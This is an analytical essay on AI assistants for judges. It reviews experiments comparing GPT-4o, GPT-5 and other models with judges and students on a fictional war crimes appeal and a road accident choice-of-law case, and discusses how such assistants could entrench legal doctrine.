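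The judges, the students and GPT-4o never mentioned sympathy in their reasons. GPT-4o cited the precedent in 99 percent of its decisions and the judges in 61 percent, though much of that difference disappears after adjusting for the judges' shorter answers. The groups differed more on policy. Students discussed the ruling's effect on future behaviour in 63 percent of their answers, judges in 16 percent and GPT-4o in none, even though GPT-4o reached results like the students'.

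### Attempts to make the model decide like a judge

Posner and Saran then changed GPT-4o's instructions to try to make it act more like the judges. In the original test, the rate at which it upheld convictions had differed from the judges' by an average of 21 percentage points across the four versions.

Posner and Saran first asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction, instead of deciding the case itself. It answered 18 in three of the versions and 17 in the fourth. That is about 72 percent, close to the 74 percent of judges who upheld it overall, but the forecasts barely changed with the precedent or the defendant. The average gap between the forecasts and the judges' decisions rose slightly, to 23 points. The test was not quite fair, because the prompt asked about judges of the international tribunal and they compared the answers with those of US federal judges.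 Still, the result is a warning against building a practice-matching assistant simply by asking a general model what courts would do, because the model may predict how often appeals fail without predicting which ones succeed.

Next they told GPT-4o to consider how sympathetic the defendant was, because real judges often do. The model mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as no excuse for his conduct in the war. The defendant's character still had no significant effect, even after they reworded the instruction twice. The average gap with the judges shrank to 18 points, the smallest in any of these attempts, but only because GPT-4o had stopped responding to the precedent. An assistant's decisions can therefore move closer to judges' decisions on average without becoming sensitive to the factors that influenced the judges.

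Posner and Saran tested judicial philosophy using *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In it, five fictional judges disagree about whether to convict trapped cave explorers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o was given the article and asked to predict how each judge would decide Horvat's appeal in the version of the case where precedent supported conviction. It predicted that the two strictest judges would uphold the conviction, two others would reverse it, and the last would be unable to decide. But when Posner and Saran told the model to adopt each of the five philosophies itself, it upheld the conviction every time.

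The model's answer as a legal realist was that requiring specific direction would make it hard to prosecute people who enable war crimes from a distance. Posner and Saran consider this a failure because the model used policy to defend the existing law, while a realist would depart from the law if policy called for it. That judgment seems too strict. Realism doesn't require a judge to free a general who knowingly supported an army that was committing atrocities, and a realist might well find the model's policy argument convincing. A case in which precedent led to an obviously bad result would have been a better test.

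Posner and Saran report one success. When GPT-4o was asked to say, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court had been right, its answers varied with the defendant's character, and more strongly with the precedent than before. They conclude that it "acted more like a human judge" in this role. But according to their description, the model was more likely to agree with the conviction of the *sympathetic* defendant, by an average of 22 points, which is the opposite of what the judges did. When a Gemini model later showed the same pattern, they labelled it a reversed effect. Unless the description contains a slip, the scholar prompt made GPT-4o sensitive to the defendant's character without making it any more like the judges. A final prompt, which told the model to imagine it was a subject in a social science experiment, left the original pattern unchanged.

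### Newer models on the same appeal

Posner and Saran also ran the appeal on six newer models and repeated it on GPT-4o, varying the temperature setting. In 12 of these 14 reruns, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'.

Gemini 3 Pro was closer to the students than to the judges, but it still differed from the students by 33 points on average, and from the judges by about 60. An adviser that followed the precedent every time would differ from the students by 35 points and from the judges by 58, so Gemini 3 Pro must have followed it nearly always, even when it required a reversal. That makes Gemini 3 Pro considerably more formalist than the students or GPT-4o.

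Unlike GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both temperatures, and GPT-4.1 did so at one. Posner and Saran suggest that these models responded to subtle cues in the full documents, which GPT-4o's summaries had probably lost. This cannot be right, because the details about the defendant's character appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. GPT-4o also cited Horvat's reconciliation work when told to consider sympathy.

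GPT-4.1 came closest to the judges, differing from them by an average of only 7 points at a temperature of 1.0. At 0.7, the difference was 25 points, and the model had become more likely to reverse when the precedent supported conviction. Because the resemblance depends on the temperature setting, it is hard to interpret as judicial wisdom.

### The road accident

The second case is Klerman and Spamann's road accident, in which 61 judges had 50 minutes to choose between Kansas law, with its cap, and Nebraska law. The experimenters read South Dakota's standard as selecting the state where the driver and passenger both lived at the time, so it always selected a different state from Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 all the materials and ran each of the eight versions 25 times.

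GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, and the judges did so 52 percent of the time. Posner and Saran read through the model's explanations and found them clear and accurate. They also tried several other models:

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
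| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

GPT-4.1, the model that had most resembled judges in the war crimes appeal, scored about 50 percent, no better than a coin toss. It always chose the state where the parties lived. That was right every time under South Dakota's standard and wrong every time under Wyoming's rule, which can be stated in one sentence.

Posner and Saran checked whether GPT-5 might have learned the expected answers from Klerman and Spamann's paper. The model could not identify the source of the materials and several times wrongly attributed them to Cass Sunstein. Like the materials, its answers kept describing Kansas as having a damages cap, and they showed no sign of drawing on the 2019 ruling against the cap.

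The judges followed the law more often under Wyoming's rule (10 of 13) than under South Dakota's standard (22 of 48). Thirteen is a very small sample, and each version of the case had even fewer judges. The striking contrast between the sympathetic passenger and the sympathetic driver, when the crash was in Kansas, comes from three judges in one version and two in the other. Across the whole experiment, sympathy made almost no difference. Ten of 30 judges applied the cap when the driver was sympathetic, and nine of 31 did when the passenger was.

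Judges therefore seemed to respond to sympathy in one experiment but not the other. In both experiments, the law had less influence on the judges than one would expect, and more influence on most of the models.

### Mistake, justice or discretion

Twenty-nine of the 61 judges departed from the law as Klerman and Spamann read it. They may have made mistakes, avoided a result they thought unjust, or used discretion the law gave them. An assistant that corrected these departures would help judges who had made mistakes, but it could worsen the decisions of judges who were knowingly doing justice or choosing between two lawful answers.

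The evidence for mistakes is the most direct. Posner and Saran examined the opinions of the 26 judges who departed from the South Dakota standard. Fourteen of them wrote that the parties lived in different states. That was true by the time of the trial, because the driver had moved, but the standard depends on where the parties lived when the accident happened. These judges misread the doctrine, and nobody would defend that as a policy choice.

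Nine of 23 judges made the error when it helped the passenger avoid the cap, and five of 25 made it when it led them to apply the cap. A legal realist might say that the judges wanted to avoid the cap and seized on a convenient error, but that would not explain the five who made the same error and applied it. The higher rate in the first group fits the realist's suspicion, though in groups this small the difference could easily be chance.

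The argument that judges were doing justice starts from the fact that only 19 judges applied the cap when the law called for 28 to do so. Posner and Saran call this "cap aversion", and distinguish it from sympathy because a judge may think that even an unlikeable victim deserves full compensation. The two Wyoming judges who wrongly avoided the cap both discussed it openly and relied on a public policy exception to the state's rule. They seem to have thought the result harsh and looked for a lawful way around it.

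Aversion to the cap cannot fully explain the judges' decisions, though. In South Dakota, nine of 25 judges applied the cap when the parties' shared home was in Nebraska, where the standard, as Klerman and Spamann read it, led to full compensation. They report that judges who had the standard tended to decide by the place of the accident, as if they had been given Wyoming's rule. That habit, combined with some reluctance to cut the award, fits the figures better than either does alone. When the crash was in Nebraska, both would lead a judge to Nebraska law, and 17 of 23 chose it. When the crash was in Kansas, the habit would favor Kansas law and the reluctance Nebraska law, and 16 judges chose Nebraska law while nine chose Kansas law.

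Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota decisions were departures at all, partly because the official commentary on the standard says only that the state where both parties live is "likely" to have the most significant relationship. The materials also let a court consider which state has the better law. Their example is the opinion that called the shared home trivial, but that opinion also contains what their appendix lists as a factual error. Its author supposed that the driver might have been living in Nebraska only because of a prison sentence, although the materials say that both parties had lived there all their lives.

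If every South Dakota decision without an obvious mistake counted as a legitimate use of the standard, the judges' score would rise from 52 to about 70 percent. The gap with GPT-5 would be much smaller, and the rest would come mostly from the error about where the parties lived. An assistant could catch that error without recommending a result, by pointing to the line in the commentary and the date of the driver's move.

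If the standard does allow both answers, GPT-5's consistency has a drawback. It chose the state of the shared home in all 100 of its South Dakota runs. A judge who asked it for a recommendation would have received a correct, well-argued answer but might not have learned that the other answer was also open to her. Repeating the question exposes an unstable model, but it would not have revealed this.

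GPT-4o was less consistent. It got 21 of its 200 runs wrong, all in South Dakota when the parties lived in Kansas, and each error avoided the cap. Twelve of the 21 explanations repeated the judges' mistake about where the parties lived, and seven cited Nebraska's lack of a cap as one reason. None of the 17 judges who made the same wrong choice mentioned the cap. Unlike GPT-5, GPT-4o seems to have shared some of the judges' tendency to avoid the cap, and its explanations were more open about it.

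### Does resembling students make the model a worse judge?

Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o's similarity to law students "decisively" contradicts the idea that it is a better judge than professional judges. If it were, they say, law students would be too, and hardly anyone believes that. Posner made the same point in a public lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School.

Most people would not want students to replace judges, but mainly for reasons the experiment did not test. Judges run trials, assess witnesses and handle parties who are hiding things. The war crimes experiment tested whether people gave weight to a precedent in a written appeal that they had to decide quickly. Students practise something similar in their exams, and they might well be better at it than judges without being fit to run a courtroom. An assistant does not run a courtroom either, so what matters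 is how it performs on the narrower task.

The argument would be stronger if judges had departed from precedent because of something they had learned on the bench. That is possible, and the seven-country study suggests that their indifference to precedent was not limited to one small group. But in Spamann and colleagues' experiment, the judges also chose a prison sentence, with a randomly assigned short, medium or long sentence as a reference point. Spamann and colleagues estimated that this arbitrary figure had more influence than the precedent did. If the judges' response to a random number did not reflect wisdom, their neglect of precedent in the same case may not have either.

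It is also hard to say what lesson the 31 American judges would have been applying. A judge who believed from experience that courts should go easier on people who make amends would favour Horvat whichever precedent was in the file. But these judges upheld his conviction much more often when the precedent was on his side.

The comparison with students is also less informative for newer models. Gemini 3 Pro follows precedent more than the students did, differing from them by a third of the decisions on average. The road accident experiment had no student group, so it cannot show whether students would have matched GPT-5.

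Posner and Saran's more cautious conclusion is easier to accept. They suggest that AI might decide low-stakes disputes where rules apply mechanically and people agree that they should, with human judges able to review the results. A judge who still makes the decision could similarly rely on the assistant mainly for points that a rule settles. Those points can be hard to identify. The experimenters thought South Dakota's standard led to one answer, while Posner and Saran thought it might allow two.

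### The "official story"

Posner and Saran's main explanation for why the models are so formalist is that they learned the official account of judging, in which the law consists of clear rules and judges merely apply them. Published opinions, textbooks and civics lessons all give this account, so a language model trained on them decides cases the way judges say they do. The training data also includes the realists' more sceptical account, but far more of the text repeats the official one.

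A model trained on the judges' written reasons in the war crimes experiment would not have learned that the defendant's character mattered. Posner and Saran give this as a reason for not training GPT-4o further on published opinions.

The official story is less convincing as an explanation of the models' decisions. GPT-4o evidently had information that judges can decide in other ways, since it predicted that two of Fuller's five judges would free Horvat. The official story also doesn't easily account for the differences between models. OpenAI presumably trained GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on much of the same legal writing, yet GPT-4o avoided the cap in some South Dakota cases, GPT-4.1 didn't apply Wyoming's rule, and GPT-5 made no errors. Posner and Saran suggest that some models avoided the cap because their training data reflected a wider view that caps are unjust. That may be so, but an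 explanation based on training texts is weak if it can account for both following the law and departing from it.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), an independent study, provides a better test. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice, whereas people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less formalist, but they remained much more rigid than people.

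An instruction to do justice made the models abandon the rules, which should not have happened if the official story had simply overwhelmed everything else they learned. It seems more likely that they treat the instruction as defining the task and follow it single-mindedly. In both of Posner and Saran's main tests, the prompt cast the model as a judge and supplied the law, and a capable model that reads those materials carefully will usually find the answer they support. This would also explain why the newer reasoning models tend to score higher, and why GPT-5 did not repeat GPT-4o's mistake about where the parties lived. But it does not explain why GPT-4o gave no weight to sympathy when told to. Posner and Saran mention another possibility, that developers have trained the models to respect the law. When asked to decide a case unethically, GPT-4o complied only after objecting, and it added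 disclaimers to its opinion.

If the official-story account is right, a general model will remain formalist whatever prompt a court gives it. Katz and Zamir's evidence suggests that a prompt can change the model's objective, but that the court will probably get an assistant that serves either law or justice and combines them poorly. Telling the Wyoming judge's assistant to "follow the law but avoid injustice" might therefore fail to produce the intended balance.

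Posner and Saran add that an AI that fully matched human judges would decide on realist grounds but write formalist reasons, and they doubt that a democracy would accept this. The objection also applies to an AI that only advises judges, because a judge cannot assess a recommendation if its stated grounds are not the real ones.

### What repeated runs can measure

The 200 runs of GPT-5 are closer to asking one adviser the same eight questions 25 times each than to asking 200 judges. The law professor Jonathan Choi has objected that such runs do not provide real variety, and Posner and Saran agree. They say they wanted to measure the model's average response, and they tested other models partly to add variety. The runs do show that GPT-5 was stable on this case. GPT-4o was less stable in the war crimes appeal. When Posner and Saran later repeated that experiment with the same settings, 24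 of the 100 decisions changed, although the overall pattern did not.

The judges worked under conditions that probably made them look worse than they are. They had no clerks, could not talk to colleagues, and had less than an hour for a job that would normally take much longer. Three of the 31 judges in the war crimes experiment recorded the opposite of what they meant, which would be very unusual in a real judgment. With more time, some of the South Dakota judges would surely have noticed that the driver's later move was irrelevant. The gap between GPT-5 and judges at their normal work is therefore probably smaller than 48 points, but these experiments do not show how much smaller.

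Other researchers have found the same consistency in sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. Katz and Zamir also found much less variation among models than among people.

Less variation makes treatment more equal if every court uses the same model, but different models can disagree completely. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which researchers asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity arises and the other side can be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. Two courts using different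 models could therefore each get consistent advice and still treat similar people in opposite ways. But in the road accident case, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed in every run, perhaps because the materials included much more law.

Posner and Saran used invented cases because researchers cannot vary one fact at a time in a real case, its correct answer may be in dispute, and the judgment may be in the model's training data. Their announced paper on real cases, *Artificial Appellate Courts*, uses language models to simulate panels of judges, but they have not yet published its results.

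No judge saw a model's answer in either experiment, although courts would use an assistant that way. Researchers could test this with the road accident case by giving half the judges GPT-5's recommendation and seeing whether those judges avoid the mistake about where the parties lived. They could also check whether judges with a reasonable argument for the place of the accident give it up because the assistant chose the shared home.

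## How each design can freeze the law

An assistant that judges consult every day helps shape the record its makers will use to build the next version. This creates a risk of entrenchment, in which the assistant makes past practice or existing doctrine harder to change. A practice-matching assistant can do this by recommending old outcomes to judges who would otherwise have decided differently, while a doctrine-applying assistant can discourage the departures from old rules through which courts sometimes improve them.

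### The feedback loop

For a practice-matching assistant, the loop has three steps:

1. The makers train the assistant on a court's past decisions.
2. The assistant advises judges in new cases, and some of them decide differently because of it.
3. The makers add those decisions to the training data and train the assistant again.

Suppose a court has been granting 30 percent of tenants' requests for more time before an eviction. Then the judges' views change, and they would now grant 70 percent on their own. They give the assistant's advice a weight of 0.6 and their own view a weight of 0.4, and the assistant repeats the grant rate from the previous round of cases. In the first round after the change, the court grants 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 46 percent. The makers retrain the assistant on those decisions, so in the second round the court grants 0.6 × 46 + 0.4 × 70, or about 56 percent. The next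 three rounds give 61, 65 and 67 percent.

The gap between the court's practice and the judges' own view starts at 40 points and shrinks by 40 percent each round, so the assistant delays the change without blocking it. The delay still harms tenants. If each round contains 100 requests, then over the five rounds the court refuses about 55 tenants whose requests the judges would have granted on their own.

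Other assumptions give different results:

| Assumption | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.6, advice repeats the last round | 46% | 56% | 61% | 65% | 67% | 70% |
| Weight 0.9, advice repeats the last round | 34% | 38% | 41% | 44% | 46% | 70% |
| Weight 0.6, advice repeats the average of the whole record, including ten old rounds at 30% | 46% | 47% | 48% | 48% | 49% | 70% |
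| Weight 0.6, and each round the judges' own view moves a fifth of the way towards the advice | 46% | 52% | 55% | 56% | 56% | 57% |
| Weight 1 (full deference) | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Training on the whole record slows the change a great deal, but makers have a good reason to do it because more cases usually give better predictions. Lasting entrenchment appears only in the last two rows. Judges who defer fully add nothing new to the record, so the assistant keeps training on its own advice. Judges whose views drift towards the advice settle at 57 percent, and nobody reading the record later could tell that the judges had once favoured 70 percent.

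All this assumes that the assistant reports a rate. Some classifiers, including the one in the 2016 Strasbourg study, output only the likelier result. If a court has granted 30 percent of a group of similar requests, such an assistant recommends refusing all of them. Suppose the judges would grant 70 percent on their own view, but follow the assistant in six cases out of ten. They then grant 0.4 × 70 = 28 percent. Refusal is still the likelier result, so the assistant keeps recommending it, and the court stays at 28 percent even though its judges neither defer fully nor change their minds. A court can avoid this by having the assistant show the rate and the earlier cases behind it, without recommending a result.

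### How far judges follow advice

The weight of 0.6 is invented, and the evidence about the real weight is thin and mostly indirect. In the seven-country experiment by Spamann and colleagues, an arbitrary reference sentence influenced judges more than precedent did. Nielsen and colleagues infer that a judge who asks a chatbot about sentencing could become anchored to its number without realising it. They add that outsiders would struggle to detect this, because judges who use ordinary chat products leave little documentation. But judges might not treat advice quite as they treat an arbitrary number in a case file. They might give more weight to a recommendation from a system they trust, or be more wary of it.

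Courts have more experience with tools that predict reoffending. Nielsen and colleagues cite a working paper by Angelova and others which found that about 10 percent of judges outperformed such a tool. Judges evidently do not always follow the tool, since a judge who did could not outperform it. The finding also suggests that most judges would have predicted no worse by following it. This supports giving the tool more weight when later events can check the prediction, but it is little help in deciding how much weight judges should give to advice on a disputed point of law.

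A court cannot simply decide how much weight these tools will carry. According to Nielsen and colleagues, many studies found that the tools affected outcomes in ways that differed from the policy courts announced when adopting them.

How judges use a language model also matters. The Shenzhen judges who chose an outcome and then asked the model to justify it gave the model little influence over who won, so their decisions would not feed its preferences back into the record, but their written reasons might. The researchers who observed them warned that the generated arguments always supported the judge's initial decision, which made errors supporting that decision easy to overlook. A later model trained on those judgments would learn any errors the judges missed.

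Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, gives reasons to expect judges to give AI recommendations more weight over time. If judges attract more criticism for rejecting a recommendation than for accepting it, they have an incentive to accept it whatever they think of its quality. They may also lose the skill to assess it. After airlines introduced autopilots, pilots became worse at interpreting unusual data and at keeping track of their own position. Similarly, a judge who has stopped working through eviction cases unaided may no longer have much of an independent view to compare with the advice. Both effects are plausible, but Crootof's evidence for them comes largely from aviation and the military, where people work under time pressure that a judge can usually escape by adjourning.

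### Biased practice and a changing treaty

The loop carries forward bad habits along with good ones. If the judges have already given up a bias, an assistant that reports rates will prolong it for a few rounds, as in the first row of the table. An assistant that gives only verdicts can make it much worse. Suppose the court used to grant 45 percent of requests from one group of tenants and 55 percent from another, for no good reason, and its judges would now grant 50 percent from each. The assistant recommends refusing everyone in the first group and granting everyone in the second. If the judges give that advice a weight of 0.6, the court grants 20 percent of requests from the first group and 80 percent from the second, widening the original gap from 10 points to 60.

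Pasquale and Cashwell warn that prediction software would both record what courts do and act as "an engine of influence" on them. In the 2016 Strasbourg study, the most predictive topic for Article 8 prominently included the words "son" and "russian". If the Court used such a model to decide which applications to hear first, it might put sons ahead of daughters and Russians ahead of Poles. Those words may have helped predict the old cases, but using them to rank new applicants would deny people a hearing on the merits of their own case.

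Pasquale and Cashwell also describe how prediction software can freeze the law before a case reaches a judge. If past judges were biased against a kind of claimant, the software may forecast defeat for a good claim, and the lawyer may never bring it to the judges who would now accept it. In the tenants' example, this would remove the decisions that raise the grant rate. Knowing about the bias is still valuable, because a court that can see the pattern can correct it. The harm comes from using the pattern to recommend decisions or turn away clients.

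The European Court of Human Rights is especially hard to model from its past decisions, because it treats the Convention as a "living instrument" and interprets it in light of present-day conditions, not those of 1950. A judge deciding whether treatment is degrading therefore needs to know today's standards, but past decisions show how earlier judges applied the standards of their time. An assistant that matches those decisions can recommend a new interpretation only after judges have adopted it against the assistant's advice.

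The Court's results change over time. In the data from *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025), Chambers found a violation in 87 percent of Article 6 cases before 2015 and 70 percent from 2015 onwards. An assistant that repeated the old rate would have overstated the chance of a violation by almost 18 percentage points.

These figures do not show why the rate fell. The judges may have read Article 6 more narrowly, or national courts may have improved. Committees may have taken over more of the repetitive cases, leaving the Chambers with the doubtful ones. Only a new reading of Article 6 would justify different advice about an identical case, but a model fitted to outcomes cannot distinguish it from the other explanations.

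The Court made better use of its record in *Vilho Eskelinen*, where it used its own past cases as evidence against the *Pellegrin* test. An assistant that collected those cases and showed where the test had caused trouble would have helped the judges reconsider it. An assistant that used the same cases to forecast the outcome would probably have recommended the result that *Pellegrin* required.

### Technological–legal lock-in

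Crootof's main argument is that the law becomes harder to change once a court has organised its work around an AI system. The common law, which judges develop case by case, usually changes in small steps, and a series of minor rulings can redirect it. Judges also learn from experience, and younger judges eventually replace them, but an AI system changes only if somebody pays to update it. Crootof uses the term "technological–legal lock-in" for the permanence that rules and procedures acquire when people translate them into software.

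Once a system is in use, it is hard to change, partly because officials get used to it, other systems come to depend on it, and groups that benefit from it lobby to keep it. Software is also less visible than a statute. Crootof compares software to the highways and railway tracks that American communities built after 1948 to keep neighbourhoods segregated. The roads and tracks had the same effect as a rule that would have been illegal if written down, and people later described the segregation as a matter of choice.

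Crootof doubts that judges will notice when the system has fallen behind, because courts adopt these systems partly to confine human discretion to exceptional cases. When society's views shift, unfair results become common, so none of them looks exceptional. Judges may also come to see the system's categories as the natural way to organise a case, and perhaps the only one.

Translating a rule into software can also fix a choice that nobody debated. Crootof describes an experiment in which groups of programmers automated the enforcement of New York speed limits. They had to decide whether to issue a ticket for every small infraction, how much to allow for sensor error, and whether several violations close together counted as one. For the same driving, programs written to follow the letter of the law issued an average of about 498 tickets, and programs written to follow its intent issued 1.5.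 A programmer makes such choices once for everybody, whereas police officers make them at every stop, so this form of lock-in is as much a risk for doctrine-applying assistants as for practice-matching ones.

Lock-in can be desirable. Crootof mentions Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast, and countries that adopt constitutions they cannot easily amend. A society might likewise want software to protect a right against brief shifts in public opinion. But someone has to choose what to lock in, and today that is often a company with its own interests. If an elected legislature chose instead, it would still bind later legislatures to its views.

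Parts of this argument are out of date. Crootof thought AI was particularly ill-suited to applying rules, which judging often requires, but GPT-5's results in the road accident case suggest otherwise. Updating is also easier now, because a court can change what a language model does by adding a new judgment to its materials, without retraining anything. That weakens the technical argument much more than the institutional one, because someone must still have the job of noticing that the law has changed.

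Crootof recommends compulsory updates and planned obsolescence, with a dedicated budget for both, and notes that the law professor Eugene Volokh has proposed replacing AI judges every three years. Such a schedule would help a practice-matching assistant most if its makers dropped old cases when they retrained it. It would not help at all if judges always followed the assistant's advice, because the recent cases would then only repeat the old advice.

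AI can also change, more slowly, what people want from judges. Re and Solow-Niederman's *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019) distinguishes "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, from "codified justice", which favours standardization. AI promises efficiency and at least the appearance of impartiality, so its use encourages people to value codified justice, which in turn makes them readier to accept more AI. Re and Solow-Niederman expect the effect to be greatest in areas such as criminal justice and appeals, where many people consider discretion most important. Crootof quotes their further prediction that judging may become less appealing and that the remaining judges will have less "influence, authority, and moxie".

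This resembles the table's row on judges' views drifting towards the advice, except that here judges stop wanting to use their discretion at all. This is a forecast, as nobody has measured the drift. A formalist might welcome some of it, since standardization helps courts treat like cases alike. The loss is clearest where the law deliberately leaves room for judgment, as South Dakota's standard does.

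Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, draws on the philosopher Iris Murdoch to argue that law can help people see morally important things they had missed, and that AI adjudication disrupts this process. An assistant that sorted a case by the features that mattered in earlier ones could have this effect, because a judge who read only its summary might never see a feature that nobody had yet thought important.

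### Damages caps and the law's capacity to change

A doctrine-applying assistant avoids the feedback loop because its advice does not depend on what judges did last year. This also means its advice does not adjust when judges start deciding cases differently. Suppose the assistant in the tenants' example always recommended granting 30 percent of the requests, based on its reading of the doctrine. The court would then keep granting 46 percent for as long as the doctrine, the judges' views and the weight they gave the advice all stayed the same.

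A formalist would reply that judges should not change the law by ignoring it, but legal realists think the law improves through some of these departures. Posner and Saran write that if apparent errors help the law develop and keep public acceptance, the formalism of a language model "poses a danger to the rule of law".

Caps on damages are a good test because courts have changed their minds about them. State supreme courts have struck down caps on grounds including unequal treatment, inadequate compensation and interference with the jury's role in setting damages, which was the ground courts in Washington, Alabama, Georgia and Missouri relied on. Virginia's supreme court upheld a cap, reasoning that the jury's job is to find the facts, including the amount of the loss, and that the legislature may then limit the remedy.

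Kansas changed course within seven years. In *Miller v. Johnson*, a 2012 medical malpractice case, its supreme court upheld the state's $250,000 cap on damages for pain and other non-economic losses. Under the Kansas constitution, the right to trial by jury "shall be inviolate", but the majority allowed the legislature to restrict it in exchange for an adequate substitute, an approach lawyers call the quid pro quo test. The majority counted mandatory insurance for doctors as a substitute because it made injured patients more likely to be paid at all.

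The Kansas Supreme Court overturned that approach in *Hilburn v. Enerpipe, Ltd* (2019). Diana Hilburn was a passenger in a car that a semi-truck rear-ended in November 2010. A jury awarded her $335,000, including about $301,500 for non-economic losses. The trial judge recognised that her case differed from *Miller* but applied the cap, which reduced the award to about $283,500. The Court of Appeals believed that *Miller* bound it and declined to reconsider the test. The supreme court then abandoned the test for jury claims, held that the cap violated the right to a jury, and restored the full award. The vote was four to two, according to the ABA Journal's *Cap on pain-and-suffering damages violates Kansas Constitution, state supreme court says*.

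Neither kind of assistant would have been likely to recommend this. One trained on Kansas outcomes would have recorded *Miller* as a case that upheld the cap. It would have lost Justice Beier's partial dissent, because outcome labels record only the result. Beier also wrote *Hilburn*, which quotes that dissent at length and draws most of its reasoning from it. A doctrine-applying assistant that treated *Miller* as settled would have recommended the cap at every stage.

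Freezing the law does not always favour the same side in this dispute. Oregon's supreme court struck down a cap on damages in 1999 and upheld one in 2016, after changing its view of the same jury right. An assistant that froze Oregon's law in 1999 would have kept compensation high, while one that froze Kansas's law in 2012 would have kept it low.

Not everyone agrees that *Hilburn* was an improvement. Hathaway (2020), in *Damage Without Damages Caps*, argues that the court disregarded precedent and that the ruling could undermine judicial stability and lead courts to invalidate laws that benefit the public. The majority had answered a similar objection by saying that blindly following an unsound precedent creates more uncertainty than correcting it. An assistant that makes the law harder to change prevents bad changes as well as good ones, so how serious that objection to it is depends partly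 on how well one thinks courts use their power to change the law.

### Who may depart, and how openly

The best defence of the doctrine-applying assistant is that lower courts have no power to overrule a higher court's precedent. The trial judge and the Court of Appeals in *Hilburn* had to follow the *Miller* test, and an assistant that advised them to do so would have described their duty correctly. The law still changed, and their rulings gave the supreme court a clean case in which to reconsider the test, with a known jury award, a known reduction, and a plaintiff who had objected to the cap from the beginning.

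An assistant for the Kansas Supreme Court needs the court's standard for overruling precedent as well as its latest precedent. Under that standard, the court follows its earlier rule unless it is clearly convinced both that the rule either was wrong from the start or has become unsound because of changing conditions, and that departing from it would do more good than harm. An assistant without this standard would treat precedent as more binding than Kansas law does.

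It could also help a court apply the standard. The majority in *Hilburn* found that the first Kansas case to apply the quid pro quo test to jury rights had misread an earlier one, and that later cases never explained why the test should apply. By the time of *Miller*, 19 states had considered whether caps violated their own jury rights, and none had used the test. A capable assistant could trace those citations and compare those states' decisions. It could not settle whether overruling would do more good than harm, and two of the six justices disagreed with the rest on that question.

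Higher courts can also review open departures more easily than silent ones. An appeal court could decide whether the public policy exception that the two Wyoming judges relied on really covered a cap on damages. If it did, the ruling would clarify the law for everyone, and if not, the court could reverse their decisions. The South Dakota judges who avoided the cap when the experimenters thought it should apply never mentioned it. Even if a sense of injustice moved them, their opinions gave a higher court no argument about caps to accept or reject.

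Those judges took part in 2017 and 2018, shortly before *Hilburn*, and their reluctance to apply the cap may have anticipated the result in that case. It contributed nothing to the reasoning, though, because the Kansas court relied on the jury's right to set damages, and in the experiment a judge had set them. A realist who said the judges had sensed where the law was heading would give them too much credit.

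An assistant could make departures more open. If it stated that the rule required the cap, a judge who still wanted to avoid the cap would have to find and defend a legal ground for doing so. This works only if she writes down her reasons and others can read them. Nielsen and colleagues cite a finding that about 86 percent of decisions by US federal appeals courts in 2024 were unpublished, and warn that faulty reasoning may be hard to detect in such opinions. A judge could also ask the assistant to disguise the departure with a more conventional argument.

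The defence is weaker when no single decision counts as a departure. Klerman and Spamann remark that South Dakota's preference for the state where both parties live has arguably "morphed into a rule", although the wording of the standard gives judges more discretion. In the experiment, GPT-5 chose that state every time. If all the state's trial judges followed such advice, the other considerations in the standard would soon stop affecting outcomes. No court would have decided to replace the standard with a rule, and there would be few contrary rulings to prompt an appeal. A doctrine-applying assistant would then reinforce its own reading, since its makers would find a growing number of recent cases to support it. To avoid that, the assistant should tell the judge when the standard allows another answer and give the best argument for that answer.

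Leaving change to the higher courts also takes time. Hilburn waited more than eight years after the accident for the ruling that restored her full award. Meanwhile, some injured people whose awards judges had cut may have been unable to afford an appeal, and others may have settled because their lawyers expected the cap to apply. A doctrine-applying assistant could shorten such waits. After *Miller*, it could have told every Kansas trial judge that the cap was binding, that one justice had attacked the reasoning behind it in detail, and that no other state used the same test. The judge could then have applied the cap and explained those doubts in her opinion, where the losing party's lawyer would find them.

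## Choosing the answer key when testing an assistant

Testers score an assistant against an answer key, the set of answers they treat as correct, and the score can't be interpreted without knowing where the key came from. In the road accident experiment, judges chose between Kansas and Nebraska law in 61 cases, and their choices matched the doctrine in 52 percent of them. An assistant that always followed the doctrine in those cases would score 100 percent if the key were the doctrine, but 52 percent if the key were the judges' decisions. For an assistant that copied each judge's decision, the two scores would be reversed.

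No assistant could copy every judge from the case papers alone, since judges who read the same version disagreed. The most it could do is give the commonest answer in each of the eight versions. The rates that Posner and Saran report imply that this would match 44 of the 61 judges:

| Assistant | Score against doctrine | Score against the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows doctrine | 100% | 52% |
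| Copies each judge | 52% | 100% |
| Gives the commonest answer in each version | 57% | 72% |
| Always recommends Nebraska law | 54% | 69% |

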